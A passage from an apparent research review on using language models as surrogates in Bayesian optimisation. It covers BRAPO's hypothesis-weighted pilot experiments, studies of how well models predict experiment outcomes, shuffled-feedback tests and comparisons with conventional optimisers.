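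2. For every idea, each hypothesis comes with two forecasts: the score in a cheap pilot experiment, and the formal score of a program built on the idea. A control program freezes these forecasts before any of the code runs.
3. The control program chooses pilots by three criteria: how much information they should provide about the hypotheses, how much the idea should raise the score, and how different the idea is from the current program and the other pilots. Each criterion fills a share of the pilot budget.
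4. The pilots run on fewer test cases, smaller models or shorter limits, and Bayes' rule reweights the hypotheses.
5. The agents read the results, revise or replace their hypotheses, and propose complete programs.
6. Every agent forecasts the formal score of every proposed program. The control program pools the forecasts and formally evaluates the program with the largest expected improvement.

If $q(j)$ is the weight of hypothesis $j$ before the pilots and $y_a$ is the score of pilot $a$, the new weight is

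$$w(j) \propto q(j)\prod_a p(y_a \mid j).$$

Some of the weight goes to a reserve for explanations that no agent has stated. Its forecast covers a wider range of scores than the hypotheses' forecasts do. Suppose one hypothesis about train.py is that slow attention code limits the model, and another is that the learning rate falls too early. Each has a weight of 0.45, the reserve has 0.10, and a pilot tests faster attention code.

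| Pilot result | Slow attention | Learning rate | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gain | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Little change | 19% | 79% | 30% |
| Much worse | 1% | 1% | 20% |

After a clear gain, the weights become 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. If the score is much worse, the reserve's weight rises to 0.69, because that result is unlikely under either hypothesis. Without the reserve, the two hypotheses would still have equal weights after this result. Bayes' rule cannot supply a new explanation, but the shift is a sign that the agents should look for one.

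BRAPO does not need a kernel over programs. A pilot of one program changes the forecast for another if the same hypothesis makes predictions about both, however different their code is. Expected improvement is defined as usual, but the search only has to calculate it for a few existing programs. In the final choice among these programs, the control program weights all the agents' forecasts equally, so the Bayesian weights affect the choice only through the revisions that agents make after reading them.

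Yu and colleagues tested BRAPO on four tasks: planning routes, solving a logic problem called maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), training a simulated running robot, and training a small language model on the enwik8 text. Each system ran three independent searches per task, with ten formal evaluations per search, including one of the starting program. BRAPO had the best average result on all four tasks, two of which are shown in the table.

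| System | MaxSAT score (higher is better) | enwik8, bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.617 ± 0.144 | 1.628 ± 0.069 |
| AdaEvolve | 0.617 ± 0.036 | 1.599 ± 0.117 |
| BRAPO without hypotheses or pilots | 0.771 ± 0.033 | 1.606 ± 0.031 |
| BRAPO | 0.815 ± 0.064 | 1.548 ± 0.009 |

Full BRAPO beat the reduced version by about three standard errors on enwik8, but by only about one on MaxSAT. On MaxSAT, the reduced version also beat both evolutionary systems easily, so much of BRAPO's advantage over them came from forecasting and choosing among written programs.

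The pilots do not count towards the ten formal evaluations, and the other systems ran no pilots. If each pilot was equivalent to a tenth of a formal evaluation and BRAPO ran five in each of the nine rounds, it would have used the equivalent of 4.5 extra evaluations. The reduced version lacked both the hypotheses and the pilots, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of stating hypotheses from the benefit of running pilots. A version that used the same pilots only to screen programs would be a better comparison.

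Yu and colleagues also measured whether the forecasts improved. Over 51 formal evaluations, the later forecasts were better than the earlier ones by an average of 0.65 bits (95% interval 0.21 to 1.06), which means they typically assigned about 1.6 times as much probability to the score that occurred. The earlier forecasts were about an idea and the later ones were about a finished program, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the code.

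Evidence from a related problem supports returning statistical results to the language model. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes scientific hypotheses and a numerical program fits and weights them. Predictions were most accurate when the language model received both the weights and the remaining errors, and least accurate when it received neither. The numerical program worked the same way in every version, so the difference came from better use of its output.

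### How well language models predict an experiment

BRAPO and LLAMBO rely on language models to predict scores. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with 288 ideas for changing programs in eight past machine-learning competitions, and 269 of the ideas gave usable results. Half of the ideas were meant to improve the score, and half were plausible changes meant to worsen it. Five models received the task, the current code and score, the idea and the edit, and predicted the new score.

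| Model | Variance explained ($R^2$) | Correct direction | Slope of predicted on actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

If predicted and actual changes are roughly jointly normal, the idea a model ranks first achieves, on average, a fraction $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured relative to the average idea. For Opus 5.5, this fraction is 70%. An agent that wrote many edits and ran only the most promising would therefore have a good chance of choosing well.

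Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates the size of changes. This is true of the largest actual changes, but any imperfect forecaster would underestimate those, because an unusually large result is usually due partly to something nobody could foresee. Choosing experiments requires the reverse slope, which gives the actual change to expect after a given prediction. It equals $R^2$ divided by the slope in the table, or $0.49/0.61 = 0.80$ for Opus 5.5. The actual changes were therefore on average a fifth smaller than Opus 5.5 predicted, so its forecasts were slightly too large for choosing experiments.

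A simple statistical correction could turn such forecasts into a surrogate. The errors that remain after the correction have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.49} = 0.71$, in units of the typical spread of outcomes. A predicted gain of 1 would become $0.80 \pm 0.71$, and expected improvement needs only this mean and standard deviation. The correction would need refitting for each kind of task, since the $R^2$ of Opus 5.5 ranged from 0.39 on recognising dog breeds to 0.94 on classifying toxic comments.

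These tests probably make prediction look easier than it is late in a search. The starting programs were mediocre, and half of the ideas were intended to make them worse, so large changes in score were common. Most edits to a well-tuned train.py change the score very little, and the models were less reliable at predicting whether a small change would raise or lower the score.

The study also found that bugs rarely determined the result. When two models of different strength each implemented the same 66 ideas, the two scores for 58 of them differed by no more than a quarter of the typical spread. So when a strong agent writes a short program, a poor score is better evidence against the idea than it would be if half of all implementations were faulty.

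### What happens when the results are shuffled

A surrogate has to learn from results as they arrive. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested whether language models do this. Its agents looked for genes that affect a measured property of cells, choosing 128 genes in each of five rounds from more than 18,000. In one version the agent saw the true results, and in the other the program randomly reassigned the results among the genes already tested.

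Shuffling the results made almost no difference. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found an average of 53.1 relevant genes across five data sets with true results and 54.1 with shuffled ones. Two smaller open models showed the same pattern. The agents' success apparently came from prior knowledge of genes.

Hur and Lee say the agents made the same selections after shuffling, but in the main comparison they counted successful genes rather than checking whether the selections were identical. An agent could have changed its selections without improving them.

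Gupta and colleagues then built a hybrid in which the language model suggests five genes and a program tests their nearest neighbours in an embedding space. With Claude 4 Sonnet, one version found 179 relevant genes in the first data set, compared with 76 when random genes replaced the model's suggestions. The model's knowledge helped the search even though the model learned little from the feedback.

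Newer models do respond to results. In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro choose 12 settings for fine-tuning networks that simulate physical equations. They recreated points in past searches, swapped the scores between configurations and asked the model to choose again. Its proposal changed by about as much as if one of the 12 settings had been switched to a different named option. Rewriting the same scores in scientific notation had no such effect, although it altered more of the prompt. The experiment shows that the model's choice depends on the scores, but not that it responds to them well.

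*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) gives evidence that feedback also improves performance. On a gene-search task similar to Gupta and colleagues', every language model tested found fewer of the target genes without information on which earlier choices had succeeded. A model trained specifically to learn from such results still did better than the general-purpose models.

This improvement does not appear in every study. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) tested a language model that could repeatedly revise both a predictive model and the rule for choosing the next measurements. Across 36 biological data sets, its revisions ranked candidates no better than random revisions did, and repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation.

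A system can also pass the shuffling test without using its language model well. In *CADS* (2026), a search loop with no language model made 2.6 confirmed discoveries on average with true feedback and none with shuffled feedback, because a fixed rule retested promising candidates. When a hybrid gets worse after shuffling, the statistical part may be responsible, so the test needs a version without the language model for comparison.

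### Prior knowledge against search

In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) separated the two abilities by removing the context. The language models had to minimise unknown functions and saw only the permitted ranges and their own past results. Each method had 50 evaluations. The table shows on how many problems the language model beat each opponent, averaged over three models.

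| Problems | Against CMA-ES | Against Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Random formulas, 2 variables | 82 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Physical systems, 2 variables | 40 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| Standard test functions, 2 variables | 26 of 48 | 23 of 48 |
| Standard test functions, 5 variables | 13 of 48 | 10 of 48 |

The language models searched greedily, usually proposing a point near the best one so far, even when the prompt told them to act as Bayesian optimisers. Greedy search worked on the random formulas, which had many good local minima, but it failed when the best region was isolated or when there were more variables.

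The same study tested whether unfamiliar code causes similar trouble. Language models wrote small programs for graphics processors in CUDA, which is common, or TVM IR, which is rarer in public code. Over repeated rounds of feedback, the share of correct programs generally rose in CUDA but fell in TVM IR, which suggests that feedback helps only if the model knows enough to act on it.

Redko and colleagues also compared the agents with MetaSchedule, a conventional tool that generates many variants of a program, predicts their speed with a model fitted to earlier measurements, and times only some of them. MetaSchedule beat the agents on about 70% of the programs when the input sizes were unusually small. Its surrogate search over code works because the variants come from a restricted set of transformations and take little time to measure. GPT-style training scripts are much more familiar to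 language models, so the result should not be applied directly to train.py.

### When the language model does as well alone

Adding a statistical model to a language model does not always help. On Redko and colleagues' random formulas, language models alone beat Centaur on about four problems in five, because broad exploration wasted runs that greedy search could have used. In the neural-network tuning tasks of Brunzema and colleagues, LLAMBO performed about as well as Sara on two of three data sets. Möller and colleagues cite another study in which a language model alone matched or beat a hybrid in some settings.

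Chan and Mora Jimenez found that a language model working alone, with 20 runs per search, beat TPE in 35 of 36 matched searches and random search in all 36. Its first proposal, made before it had seen any results, was typically better than 92% of random configurations. TPE used five of its runs on random candidates and was still improving at the end of several searches, so more runs might have narrowed the gap.

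In both the tuning tasks and Chan and Mora Jimenez's searches, the language model had a useful description of the problem, and good settings were easy to reach from its first guesses. In the simulated reactions, the first guesses were also good, but the optimum was much further from them, and LLAMBO's final regret was at least ten times Sara's.
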